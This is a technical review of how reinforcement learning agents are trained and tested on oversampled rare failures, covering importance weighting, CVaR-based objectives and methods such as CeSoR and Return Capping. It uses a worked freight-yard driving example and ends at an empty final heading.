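# Oversampling failure states in reinforcement learning: methods, corrections and evidence

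## Why rare failures teach an agent so little, and what oversampling changes

Oversampling failure states means training a reinforcement learning agent on more failures, or on more of the situations that lead to them, than it would meet in ordinary operation. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Training runs in episodes, each a complete attempt at the task. A failure is an outcome the designer marked as catastrophic, such as a crash.

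The natural frequency, p, is how often an event occurs in the conditions where the agent will work. The training frequency, q, is how often it occurs in the data the agent learns from. Oversampling makes q larger than p.

Researchers oversample failures because they are rare. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, put the US road death rate for 2023 at 1.26 per 100 million vehicle-miles, or about one death per 80 million miles. Failures can also be rare in simulation. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand upright for 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Earlier versions of such agents fall more often, so there are fewer failures to learn from as training succeeds.

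### How an agent learns from episodes

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on the field's key concepts, describes an agent that, at every step, receives an observation of the state of the world, chooses an action, and gets a reward, a number that rates how good or bad the current state is. The state is a complete description of the world, but an observation may omit parts of it, as a camera image of a road omits ice too thin to see. The sum of the rewards in an episode is the return. Many algorithms discount it by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, for some γ a little below 1.

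The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In current systems it is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters to increase the average return.

Many algorithms do this with the help of a value estimate, a learned prediction V(s) of the return from state s onwards. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, give the standard way to learn one. The agent moves from state s to state s′ and collects reward r. The algorithm then computes the temporal-difference error,

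r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the gap between what the agent expected at s and what it now has in hand plus what it now expects. The algorithm moves V(s) by a small fraction α of that error, the learning rate, and repeats this at every step.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They estimate how a small change in each of its parameters would affect the average return, then move the parameters in the direction that raises it. The exact average runs over every possible episode, so nobody can compute it. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) gives the usual estimate, which uses a batch of episodes run with the current policy. The method multiplies each episode's return R by the sum, over its steps, of ∇ log π(a|s), the direction in parameter space that makes the action taken at that step more probable, and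 then averages the results over the batch.

The gradient estimate is unbiased, so its average over many batches approaches the true gradient. But a single batch only contains information about the events that occurred in it.

### The yard example

In an invented example, a delivery vehicle crosses a freight yard, and in 1 episode in 10,000 there is ice that its sensors cannot detect. Driving slowly returns 9, with or without ice. Driving fast returns 10 on dry ground but ends in a crash on ice. The crash penalty is either 5,000 or 20,000, depending on how bad the designer considers a crash.

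With a crash penalty of 20,000, driving fast has an average return of 0.9999 × 10 − 0.0001 × 20,000, or about 8.0. Going slowly returns 9, so the vehicle should go slowly. With a penalty of 5,000, driving fast returns about 9.5, so a vehicle that maximises its average return should go fast and accept a crash about once every 10,000 crossings. The two speeds have equal returns when 10(1 − x) − Cx = 9, where x is the frequency of ice and C is the penalty, which gives x = 1/(C + 10).

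| Crash penalty | Average return, fast | Average return, slow | Better choice | Break-even ice frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 8.0 | 9 | slow | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 9.5 | 9 | fast | about 1 in 5,000 |

An agent that learns from experience will rarely see ice. A batch of 1,000 episodes has about a 9.5 per cent chance of containing any, and a batch of 10,000 still has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. An agent that has seen no ice behaves as if the probability of ice were zero. Its fast runs have returned 10 and its slow runs 9, and it cannot tell from this data whether it is in the yard with the 20,000 penalty, the yard with the 5,000 penalty, or a yard where ice never forms.

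Batches that do contain ice make driving fast look worse than it is. If the vehicle drove fast in all 1,000 episodes and crashed once, with a penalty of 20,000, the batch average is −10. A batch of that size averages 10, −10 or lower, never close to the true 8.0. With the 5,000 penalty, one crash lowers the batch average to 5.0, below the 9 for driving slowly, and the update pushes the policy towards more caution than the true frequency of ice justifies.

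Value estimates swing in the same way. Suppose the estimate for driving fast has settled at 10 and the learning rate is 0.01. One crash with a reward of −20,000 produces an error of −20,010 and drops the estimate to −190. Each dry run at speed then closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap to 10, so the estimate is back above 9 after about 530 of them. An agent that kept trying the fast option would rate it above the slow one about 95 per cent of the time, although slow is right. An agent that always took the action with the higher estimate would stop driving fast after its first crash, so it would never collect the dry runs that could correct the estimate. In the version of the yard where a crash has a reward of −5,000, driving fast is right, and this agent would keep driving slowly.

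### Noise, and how much data it takes to beat it

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the general form of the problem. If a failure has probability p, the penalty must be larger than about 1/p for the agent to give up ordinary reward to avoid it. In the yard, where caution gives up one point, that threshold is about 10,000, which lies between the two penalties of 5,000 and 20,000. But the variance of the return grows roughly as p times the square of the penalty. For the 20,000 penalty, the variance is 40,000 and the standard deviation is 200 per episode, while the expected returns of the two choices differ by only 1. It takes about 40,000 fast runs for the standard error of the average to fall to 1. With the 5,000 penalty, the expected returns differ by 0.5, and it takes about 10,000 runs for the standard error to fall to that size.

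If accidents occur only at their natural frequency, an agent waits 1/p episodes on average for one, where p is the probability of an accident in an episode. Any algorithm that learns by minimising expected cost then needs at least that many episodes, which is impractical when p is one in a billion. One proposed remedy is to take safety out of the learned part of the system and enforce it with fixed constraints on the vehicle's path. Oversampling can instead use a simulator, where the designer can add hazards such as ice without waiting for them to occur naturally.

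Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, divide training data into a rare critical part and a normal part. They assume that the normal samples' contributions to the gradient average out to zero, so these samples add noise but no signal. If the squared size of a sample's contribution also does not depend on which part it comes from, discarding the normal samples reduces the variance to at most its original value multiplied by the critical share of the data. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

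The argument for concentrating on the critical cases rests on a strong first assumption, which the yard violates. Only the dry episodes there give the agent a reason to drive fast, so an agent trained on ice alone would crawl under either penalty. Liu and Feng themselves warn against keeping only the crashes, because estimating the gradient also requires near misses, the episodes in which the vehicle got into danger and out again.

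This problem also affects real algorithms in practice. In *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) tested a simulated ant-like robot rewarded for moving forward. Above a speed of 2, the robot had a 5 per cent chance of damage, which is five hundred times the frequency of ice in the yard. Damage brought a large penalty and ended the episode. Ordinary policy gradient training improved for about 750 updates and then got markedly worse, because the robot had learned to run faster than 2 and had not been damaged often enough in training to learn not to.

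The algorithm probably contributed, because it limits how far the policy can shift in a single update, a common safeguard against instability. Without that limit, an unbiased gradient would be correct when averaged over many batches, since one large push towards caution would outweigh many small pushes towards speed. The limit stops the large push from making up for the small ones. In the yard, roughly nine batches in ten would move the policy a step towards driving fast, and the tenth would move it back by a step of similar length.

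An evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by their results instead of using gradients, would still rank fast yard policies above slow ones if it scored them on ice-free batches. Ecoffet and André (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, found that rarity did not affect an evolution strategy, even though gradient information was scarce. However, they studied an agent that must find a cooperative partner among many who will not cooperate. The rare event there is a reward, and it occurs at most once per episode, which is quite different from a failure that most batches never contain.

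### What changes when failures become common in training

If the designer puts ice in 1 training episode in 10, every batch of reasonable size contains crashes, and the agent quickly learns what driving fast on ice does. In the 20,000 version, it correctly learns to go slowly.

In the 5,000 version, the agent also learns to drive slowly, which is wrong. Driving fast has an average return of about −491 in this training data, far below the 9 for driving slowly, and the agent cannot tell that ice is a thousand times rarer outside the training data. Much less oversampling can cause the same error. Ice has a natural frequency of 1 in 10,000 and the break-even frequency is about 1 in 5,000, so doubling the ice is enough to bring the agent to the point where it switches to driving slowly.

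*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a hypothetical self-driving car meets hard-to-see ice too often in training, comes to assume that ice is common, and drives slowly in fair weather. In the paper's own driving experiment, however, the automatic choice of training tracks showed the agent less ice than it would have met by chance, so a scheme for selecting "hard" episodes does not always select the dangerous ones. Liu and Feng note the same two errors in models of other road users, where overestimating dangerous behaviour makes a car too timid and underestimating it leads to unexpected failures.

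Inflating the frequency of failures in training does no harm when the right decision stays the same. In the ant experiment, Paul and colleagues let an outer optimiser set how often damage occurred in training, and it settled at about one half, ten times the natural 5 per cent. The resulting policies did well at the natural frequency. Policies trained with the chance of damage fixed anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 eventually did well too, without any adjustment for the altered odds. Running faster than 2 was a bad choice at 5 per cent and a worse one at 50, as with the 20,000 penalty in the yard. A designer cannot count on this without knowing beforehand which side of the break-even point a problem lies on.

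### The importance-weight identity

There is an exact way to train on one set of frequencies and compute averages for another. Let p(x) be the natural probability of an outcome x, q(x) its probability in training, and f(x) any quantity whose average is of interest, such as the return. Then

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term on the left-hand side by q(x) gives the right-hand side, which rewrites the average of f under p as the average of (p/q)·f under q. A designer can therefore draw samples from the altered distribution q, known as the proposal distribution, multiply each sample's value of f by its importance weight p/q, and average the results to estimate the natural average. The same holds for integrals.

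With ice in 1 training episode in 10, an icy episode gets the weight 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 and a dry one 0.9999/0.9, about 1.11. A crash with a penalty of 20,000 then counts as −20 and a dry fast run as 11.1. One tenth of the first plus nine tenths of the second is 8.0, the value at the natural frequency. The same calculation with the 5,000 penalty gives 9.5, so both verdicts are right again. The standard deviation for the larger penalty also falls from 200 to about 9, so fewer than 100 fast runs give as precise an estimate as 40,000 did at the natural frequency.

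The gain depends on choosing a sensible q. If the designer puts ice in 999 of every 1,000 episodes, dry runs become the rare, noisy event, and each carries a weight of about 1,000. Frank and colleagues warn that importance weights can add high variance to the updates, so they adjust the training frequency during learning.

The identity requires only that q(x) be positive wherever p(x)·f(x) is not zero. Uesato and colleagues state this condition for the case where f is the probability of failure. Weights only rescale outcomes that occur in training, so an outcome that never occurs there is missing from the weighted average. If the training yard has no ice, the weighted average for driving fast is 9.999 whatever the penalty.

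The episodes q must cover depend on f, the quantity being averaged. A designer who wants to estimate only the probability that a fast vehicle crashes can sample icy episodes alone, because f is zero on dry ground. Estimating the return requires dry episodes too.

In a real simulator the condition can fail without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues point out that driving simulators nearly always vary their physical parameters independently of one another, so that dangerous combinations such as low tyre grip, late braking and poor visibility appear neither realistically nor at a rate the tester controls. If a combination occurs on real roads and never in the simulator, no choice of weights will bring it back. (For the weights to be exact, p also has to be known, and for rare events it is often only an estimate.)

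### What exactly the designer oversamples

"More failures" can mean several different changes to the training data, and they differ in how far they can mislead the agent about risk.

A designer can oversample states that the agent can recognise. If most crashes happen at a blind corner by the loading dock, the designer can start more episodes there. The agent sees the corner each time, and what happens next still follows the natural odds.

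A designer can leave the agent's current situation unchanged and oversample the chance outcomes that may follow. Frank and colleagues model a rare event, such as a link in a computer network going down or a gust of wind rolling a robot over, that occurs in each state s with a small probability ε(s), whatever the agent does. If the event doesn't occur, what happens next depends on the agent's action as usual. Their simulator replaces ε(s) with a larger value, ε̂(s), and changes nothing else. A step on which the event occurs gets the weight ε/ε̂, and any other step gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). Because the event can occur at any step, an episode's overall weight is the product of the weights of all its steps.

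A designer can also oversample whole episodes with a hidden condition, a feature of the environment that affects outcomes but that the agent cannot determine when it acts. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) formally defines a similar concept, "aleatoric parameters", as properties whose value cannot be fully determined at each point of an episode. The ice in the yard is an example. Paul and colleagues study features of this type, which they call environment variables, such as localisation errors and wind. A simulator can set these at the start of each run, but a real robot cannot choose them. Unlike a gust, a hidden condition can persist through the episode and leave traces, so a vehicle whose wheels slip on the first metre has some information about the next ten.

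The agent can recognise icy episodes if the vehicle has a thermometer and a camera that picks up frost. With neither sensor, it can't tell these episodes from the others, and oversampling them without reweighting can teach it the wrong speed for every crossing.

Oversampling methods fall into four families. Replay methods store past experience and train more often on recorded failures or on steps with large prediction errors. Restart methods save states from shortly before a failure and begin new episodes from them. Rare-event simulation makes dangerous events more likely in the simulator, usually with importance weights to correct for the changed probabilities. Adversarial and environment-generation methods train a second system, or run a search, to produce disturbances and environments in which the agent does badly.

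## Choosing the objective: average return, the worst cases, or a limit on failures

A designer has to choose the objective, the quantity that training maximizes, before choosing how often ice appears in training, because the right frequency depends on the objective. Ice in 1 training episode in 10 is a thousand times too much for a designer who wants the best average return under natural conditions, but one who cares mainly about the worst crossings wants some of that excess.

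### Three objectives in the yard

So far, this report has used the expected return, E[R], as the objective. Driving slowly has the higher expected return when the penalty for a crash is 20,000, and driving fast does when the penalty is 5,000.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. Let q be the α-quantile, the return that marks the top of that worst fraction. If returns vary continuously, CVaR is E[R | R ≤ q]. Yard returns do not: the 5 per cent quantile of fast driving is 10, every fast crossing returns 10 or less, and the formula collapses into the ordinary average. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give a version that works in both cases,

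CVaR_α(R) = max over y of { y − E[max(y − R, 0)] / α },

where the best y is the quantile q.

At α = 5 per cent, the worst 500 of 10,000 fast crossings include on average one crossing on ice and 499 dry ones. With the 20,000 penalty, the icy crossing lowers their mean return from 10 to (−20,000 + 4,990)/500, or about −30. With the 5,000 penalty, the mean is about −0.02. Driving slowly returns 9 every time, so its CVaR is 9, which is higher than that of driving fast under either penalty.

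For the fast vehicle, CVaR has the same effect as multiplying the frequency of ice by 1/α, which is 20 here. In the 5,000 version, fast and slow driving break even when ice is about twice as frequent as it naturally is, so slow driving has the better CVaR for any α below about one half.

The quantile alone would be a poor objective. Luo and Delage reject it because it does not reflect how bad the returns below it are. For fast driving, it is 10 however large the crash penalty is. *R2L* (2025) proposes a related objective, the probability that the return reaches a chosen threshold. This probability also does not depend on the size of the penalty. In the yard example, a threshold of 9.5 favours driving fast, which reaches it 99.99 per cent of the time, while a threshold of 9 favours driving slowly.

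A designer can also maximise E[R] subject to P(failure) ≤ δ, where δ is the highest acceptable failure probability. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists limits of this form on blackouts, bankruptcies and deaths in intensive care. If a failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected total cost of an episode equals its probability of failure, so algorithms that limit an average cost can handle the problem. The yard's designer can then drop the crash penalty from the return. A limit of 1 crash in 5,000 crossings allows driving fast every time. A limit of 1 in 100,000 allows it in one crossing out of ten, which gives an average return of about 9.1.

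This limit counts all crashes equally. If severity matters, the designer can limit the CVaR of the costs instead. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) writes that constraint as η + m ≤ ℓ, where η is a high quantile of the cost, m is the average amount by which costs above η exceed it, and ℓ is the limit.

### How much of the tilt to keep

When the objective is expected return, oversampling is used to reduce noise, and the importance weights p/q must remove all of its effect on the averages. The same holds under a limit on failures, because the return and the failure probability are both averages over episodes at their natural frequencies. Without weights, a fast vehicle trained with ice in 1 episode in 10 appears to crash in 1 crossing in 10, which would exceed any sensible limit on failures.

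CVaR at 5 per cent calls for 20 times the natural ice, and this training data has 1,000 times as much. The weights still have work to do, but they should bring the factor down to 20, not to 1. If the designer leaves them out, each of the two speeds gets exactly the value it would have under CVaR at α = 0.1 per cent, so the designer has adopted a very severe risk level without choosing it. (The match is exact only because the icy crossings are also the worst ones. Oversampling a condition that the policy handles well serves no risk-averse purpose.)

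A risk-averse objective alone does not add failures to the training data. If a batch contains no ice, even its worst fast crossings return 10, so CVaR computed from that batch favours driving fast.

### Training on the worst episodes

Early methods ran many simulations and learned from the bad ones. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trained a simulated hopping robot whose mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia varied between episodes. Each iteration drew 240 versions of the robot and ran one episode on each. The first 100 of the 200 iterations updated the policy from every episode, because using only the worst episodes from the start made learning unstable. The remaining iterations used only the worst 10 per cent.

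Compared with using every episode throughout, keeping only the worst 10 per cent lowered EPOpt's mean return from about 3,200 to 3,063 but raised its 10th-percentile return from 1,354 to 2,848. That gain is worth the small loss in the mean. Keeping only the worst 5 per cent gave lower returns than the 10 per cent setting on both measures, with a mean of 2,889 and a 10th percentile of 2,633. EPOpt gives bad episodes more influence but doesn't generate more of them. At the 10 per cent setting, it runs 240 episodes and discards 216.

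The standard CVaR policy gradient works in much the same way. It finds the α-quantile q of the returns in a batch of N episodes, discards the episodes above it, and averages

(R − q) · Σ ∇ log π(a|s)

over the αN that remain. Since R − q is never positive, each update makes the actions in the worst episodes less probable, in proportion to how far the episode fell below q.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can fail, using a small maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. A short path crosses a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32. The agent cannot know beforehand whether the guard will be there. The expected loss to the guard, 6.4 points, is smaller than the loss from the extra steps on the long path, so the short path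 has the higher average return, but the long path has the higher CVaR at 5 per cent.

Early in training, about 70 per cent of episodes took the short path and 10 per cent the long one. With the standard CVaR gradient, the agent learned to avoid the guard, and long-path episodes rose to as much as half of a batch. None of these successful episodes was ever among the worst 5 per cent, so the algorithm discarded them all. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches were all ones in which the agent had wandered about and lost the full 32 points. Because their returns were identical, R − q was zero for each of them, so the gradient vanished and learning stopped.

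Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. They also bound the chance of escaping it. Suppose the worst fraction β of a policy's returns are all equal, with β larger than α. The probability that any of the next n updates gets past that plateau is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and batches of 400, the bound is below one in ten million even over a million updates. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) reports the same vanishing gradient in a modified version of the maze.

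### CeSoR: sampling bad conditions, then narrowing the objective

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, separates bad luck from bad choices. It oversamples unfavourable conditions and lets the policy learn from good and bad episodes alike at first. It needs a simulator, or some other means of controlling part of the environment's randomness. In the maze the controlled conditions are the probability of a guard and the average toll. Each training step proceeds as follows:

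1. Draw 400 sets of conditions, 80 from the natural distribution and 320 from a tilted one, and run an episode under each.
2. Give each natural episode a weight of 1 and each tilted episode its importance weight.
3. Find the worst episodes and refit the tilted distribution to the conditions under which they occurred, using the weights. This is the cross-entropy method. In the maze it only requires a weighted average of how often a guard was present and of the tolls. The cut-off for "worst" is at least the 20 per cent quantile of the tilted returns, so the fit always has enough episodes, and it moves towards the natural 5 per cent tail over many steps.
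4. Update the policy with the weighted CVaR gradient at a temporary risk level α′, using a quantile estimated from the natural episodes alone.

The temporary level α′ starts at 1, where the objective is the ordinary average return, and falls linearly to the target α over the first 80 per cent of training. In the maze, with 250 steps and a target of 5 per cent, α′ is about 0.53 at step 100 and reaches 0.05 at step 200. The natural episodes keep supplying the sampler with conditions that may become dangerous later, as the policy changes. Once the agent had learned the long path, the toll no longer affected its returns, and the tilted distribution drifted back towards the natural one.

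If the sampler matched the worst fraction α exactly and the quantile were known, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its former value. Real samplers match that fraction only approximately.

| Method in the guarded maze | Mean return | CVaR at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CVaR with a learned distribution of returns | −32 | −32 |
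| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR gave up 2 points of average return but removed most of the loss in the tail. It needed both the schedule and the sampler. Without the schedule, the agent failed to learn from successful episodes, just as it did under the standard method. Without the sampler, it settled on the short path while α′ was high and had stopped trying the long one by the time the objective became risk-averse.

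It is less clear than Greenberg and colleagues suggest why the sampler keeps the agent cautious in the early phase. Exact weights correct for the oversampling in expectation, so at α′ near 1 the update should still favour the short path on average. But in the experiments they clipped the weights to between 1/5 and 5, so a condition sampled a thousand times too often would get a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.001. This clipping may cause some of the caution, but the two ablations don't isolate its effect.

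The other benchmarks used α = 1 per cent. In a driving game, the agent follows an erratic car that brakes hard with probability 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so it does this in about 4 per cent of episodes. CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28 per cent relative to the baselines and avoided the rare collisions that occurred under the ordinary policy gradient. In a server-allocation task, requests surge about once in 72 episodes. There, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 44 per cent relative to the ordinary gradient and by 17 per cent relative to the standard CVaR gradient. Its average cost was 7 per cent higher than that of the ordinary gradient and 33 per cent lower than that of the CVaR gradient, which always ran eight servers.

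These gains are solid, but they were measured on hazards that occur in 1 to 20 per cent of episodes. Ice in the yard is more than a hundred times rarer than the rarest of these, and a sampler that refits itself to bad episodes has to draw some before it can adapt.

### Newer ways to optimise CVaR

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses the episodes that the standard gradient discards. It replaces any return above a cap with the cap itself, then maximises the ordinary average. The paper proves that if the cap equals the α-quantile of the CVaR-optimal policy's returns, any policy that maximises the capped average is also CVaR-optimal. In the yard at α = 5 per cent, the CVaR-optimal policy drives slowly, so the cap is 9. Capping removes the one-point reward for speed but leaves the risk of a crash, so slow driving has the higher capped average whatever the crash penalty.

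Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during training and keeps it at or above a chosen minimum. In a harder version of the guarded maze, all six runs of Return Capping found the CVaR-optimal path. A CVaR version of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, found it in two of six runs, and the standard CVaR gradient never reached the target. The results depended heavily on the minimum. When it was too high, the agent settled on the short path. Mead and colleagues also criticise CeSoR's gradual schedule, because a policy that starts out risk-neutral can stay that way when the cautious policy is very different.

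Luo and Delage add a second learning signal, based on the quantiles of the tail, that can use every step of every episode. In their maze, Return Capping did not always reach the cautious path, while their method reached it quickly. They left CeSoR out of the comparison because it requires control over the environment's randomness. It is not yet known whether the quantile part of their method converges from an arbitrary starting point. Their tests also set α at 10 or 20 per cent and made the risky region noisy in every episode, so they did not cover rare failures.

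For more extreme risk levels, *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) fits a statistical model to the losses beyond a threshold and computes CVaR from the fitted curve. In financial hedging, policies trained this way behaved much like ordinary CVaR policies in normal conditions and lost less in extreme scenarios. The method uses moderately bad outcomes to estimate how bad the extreme ones are, but a yard whose crossings return either 10 or −20,000 has no moderately bad outcomes.

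### Risk aversion or a larger penalty

A designer who wants fewer crashes could keep expected return as the objective and raise the crash penalty. In the yard, expected return with a penalty of about 100,000 leads to the same choice as CVaR at 5 per cent with a penalty of 5,000. When crashes are sampled at their natural frequency, estimates of the two objectives are also equally noisy, with a standard deviation of about 1,000 per fast crossing, so both need oversampling.

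One reason to keep the average is practical. Expected return splits into contributions from single steps, and value estimates rely on this. CVaR of the whole return doesn't split this way, and the best policy for it can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Another reason is that if the penalty of 5,000 reflects how bad the designer thinks a crash is, optimising CVaR sacrifices half a point per crossing to prevent crashes that aren't worth preventing at that valuation. CVaR also applies to every kind of bad return. If heavy traffic delays one crossing in ten, those delays fill most of the worst 5 per cent, and the agent may learn to avoid traffic as well as ice.

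Designers, however, rarely know how large a penalty a catastrophe should carry. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, notes that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own and rarely transfers from one problem to another, while a limit is stated in the units of the outcome itself. Mead and colleagues similarly complain that with reward shaping, it is hard to tell how much risk aversion a given change produces. In the yard example, a penalty below about 10,000 makes the agent always drive fast and a higher one makes it always drive slowly, so no penalty singles out the policy that crashes once in 100,000 crossings, whereas a limit on the failure probability does.

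The theorem behind Return Capping narrows the dispute, since it turns a CVaR problem into an expected-return problem with altered rewards. The remaining disagreement is over whether a designer can best justify a penalty for a crash, a fraction of worst outcomes to focus on, or an acceptable failure rate. When failures are clearly marked and about equally bad, the acceptable failure rate seems the easiest to justify, and using it makes clear that the altered training frequencies need correcting.

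## Finding failures to train on

Whatever the objective, the designer has to find failures before oversampling them. This is easy in the yard example, because the designer knows about the ice and can turn it on in the simulator, but in most tasks nobody has a list of what makes the agent fail.

### Why a good agent's failures are hard to find

The obvious method is to run the agent under natural conditions until it fails. If it fails with probability p, the tester needs about 3/p episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid falls about once in 110,000 episodes, so the tester would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than its whole training took. A tester who stops much sooner will probably see no failures.

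Search algorithms usually beat random testing by making small changes to the starting conditions and keeping those that bring the agent closer to failing. But if an episode is scored only 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, nearly every attempt scores 0, and the algorithm has no way to measure which of two safe episodes came closer to failing. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues ruled out the cross-entropy method, which CeSoR uses to refit its sampler. Fitting it to the fully trained humanoid would have taken far more than 300,000 episodes.

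The agent's own reward may also be a poor guide to failures. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Every successful episode earns exactly 500, however close the pole came to falling. In Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, some safe landings earn low rewards but start from different conditions than the failures do, so a search for low rewards can miss the failures.

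### Using weaker versions of the agent as a guide

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a failure predictor on the agent's training log, which records the starting conditions that made earlier, weaker versions fail. The predictor, f(x, θ), is a neural network that estimates the probability that version θ of the agent fails from starting conditions x. In their driving game, x is the shape of the track, and for the humanoid it is the initial standing pose. θ represents how far training had progressed and how much random noise training added to the agent's actions. They left out the earliest part of training, when the agent failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes.

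The search then repeats a short loop:

1. Draw many starting conditions from the natural distribution (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid).
2. Score each one with the predictor, which costs almost nothing compared with running an episode.
3. Run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. If the agent does not fail, draw a new set and try again.

Drawing a new set of starts each time protects the search against a predictor that is badly wrong about one start. If the predictor were perfect, repeatedly running the riskiest start would find failures fastest.

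| Episodes needed to find a failure: median of five agents (range) | Random testing | Failure predictor | Rerunning failures from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | found none |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |

For the humanoid, this cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The number of candidates per round also matters, but much less than having a predictor. With ten times as many candidates, the medians fell to 3 and 11 episodes, and with a tenth as many, they rose to 23 and 173.

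Rerunning the starts that had caused failures in training, most recent first, took little computation and often worked on the humanoid. But for one of the five humanoid agents, none of these starts caused another failure, and the tester had to use random testing instead. The same thing happened every time in driving. The driving agents had trained on harder tracks than the test used, so fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that could occur in the test, and the agents had learned to handle all of them. They still crashed about once in 1,000 episodes on other tracks. An agent can learn to handle the failures it met in training and still fail in other situations, which limits what any method that replays stored failures can find.

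Training on the harder tracks, which had sharper turns, cut the driving agent's failure probability roughly twentyfold. This supports training on more dangerous conditions, but the designers chose those conditions by hand. Uesato and colleagues suggest training on the failures their search finds, but they did not test this.

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Suppose the probability of failure is a product g(x)·h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of start x and h(θ) is the weakness of agent θ. If an early version of the agent fails r times as often as the final one, the predictor can learn g from 1/r as many episodes. Its estimate of h may be badly wrong for the final agent, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same number, so the ranking of starts stays the same.

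Real agents do not follow this formula exactly. An early yard vehicle might crash mostly because it takes the corner by the loading dock too wide. A predictor trained on those crashes would concentrate the tests on that corner, and if the finished vehicle corners well and crashes only on ice, the tests would be in the wrong place. The assumption held in both tasks that Uesato and colleagues studied. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, by Biagiola and Tonella, relies on a similar assumption. Their tool, Indago, trains a classifier on the environment configurations that the agent passed or failed during training, then uses the classifier's predictions in place of running the agent.

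### From finding failures to estimating how often they happen

A search that finds a failure in 33 episodes does not tell the designer how often that failure occurs naturally, and without this frequency nobody can correct for oversampling it. Uesato and colleagues use the same predictor for this too, as the basis of a proposal distribution. If f(x) is the true probability of failure from start x, the proposal that gives the least noisy estimate is

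q(x) ∝ p(x)·√f(x).

The estimate is an average over all test episodes, with each failure counted as its importance weight p/q and each safe episode as zero. Its variance depends on q only through the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all starts, and this choice of q minimizes that sum.

The rule uses the square root of the risk, rather than the risk itself, because the start does not fully determine the outcome. Suppose that 1 morning in 100 is frosty, and that a fast vehicle crashes on 1 crossing in 100 on frosty mornings and 1 in a million on others. The square-root rule puts about half the test runs on frosty mornings, and the variance is about 25 times lower than in natural testing. Sampling in proportion to f would put 99 per cent of the runs on frosty mornings. The rare crash on an ordinary morning would then have a weight of about 100, and the variance would be exactly the same as in natural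 testing.

The algorithm draws a start from the natural distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x), using the predictor's value for f. If the agent fails from a kept start, the failure counts as 1/√f(x). The algorithm then multiplies the average over the kept starts by the mean of √f over many natural starts, which it can compute without running the agent. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, provided its predictions stay above zero.

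This method needed 750 driving episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. These reductions, by factors of about 14 and 34, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first.

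The dangerous mistake is to rate a risky start as nearly safe. The sampler then rarely picks that start, so most estimates omit its failures and come out too low. Uesato and colleagues point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually errs in the other direction. They also suggest running ordinary random tests alongside and using that result if it includes several failures, which at worst doubles the cost. (General estimators for very small probabilities face the same coverage problem.)

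Better estimates also help a designer decide which version of an agent to keep. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Random testing produced no failures in 36 of them by the end of the evaluation, so it could not rank those 36. Choosing by the predictor-based estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to pick. Choosing the last version would not have worked well, because reliability rose and fell during training.

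### Rewarding an adversary for likely failures

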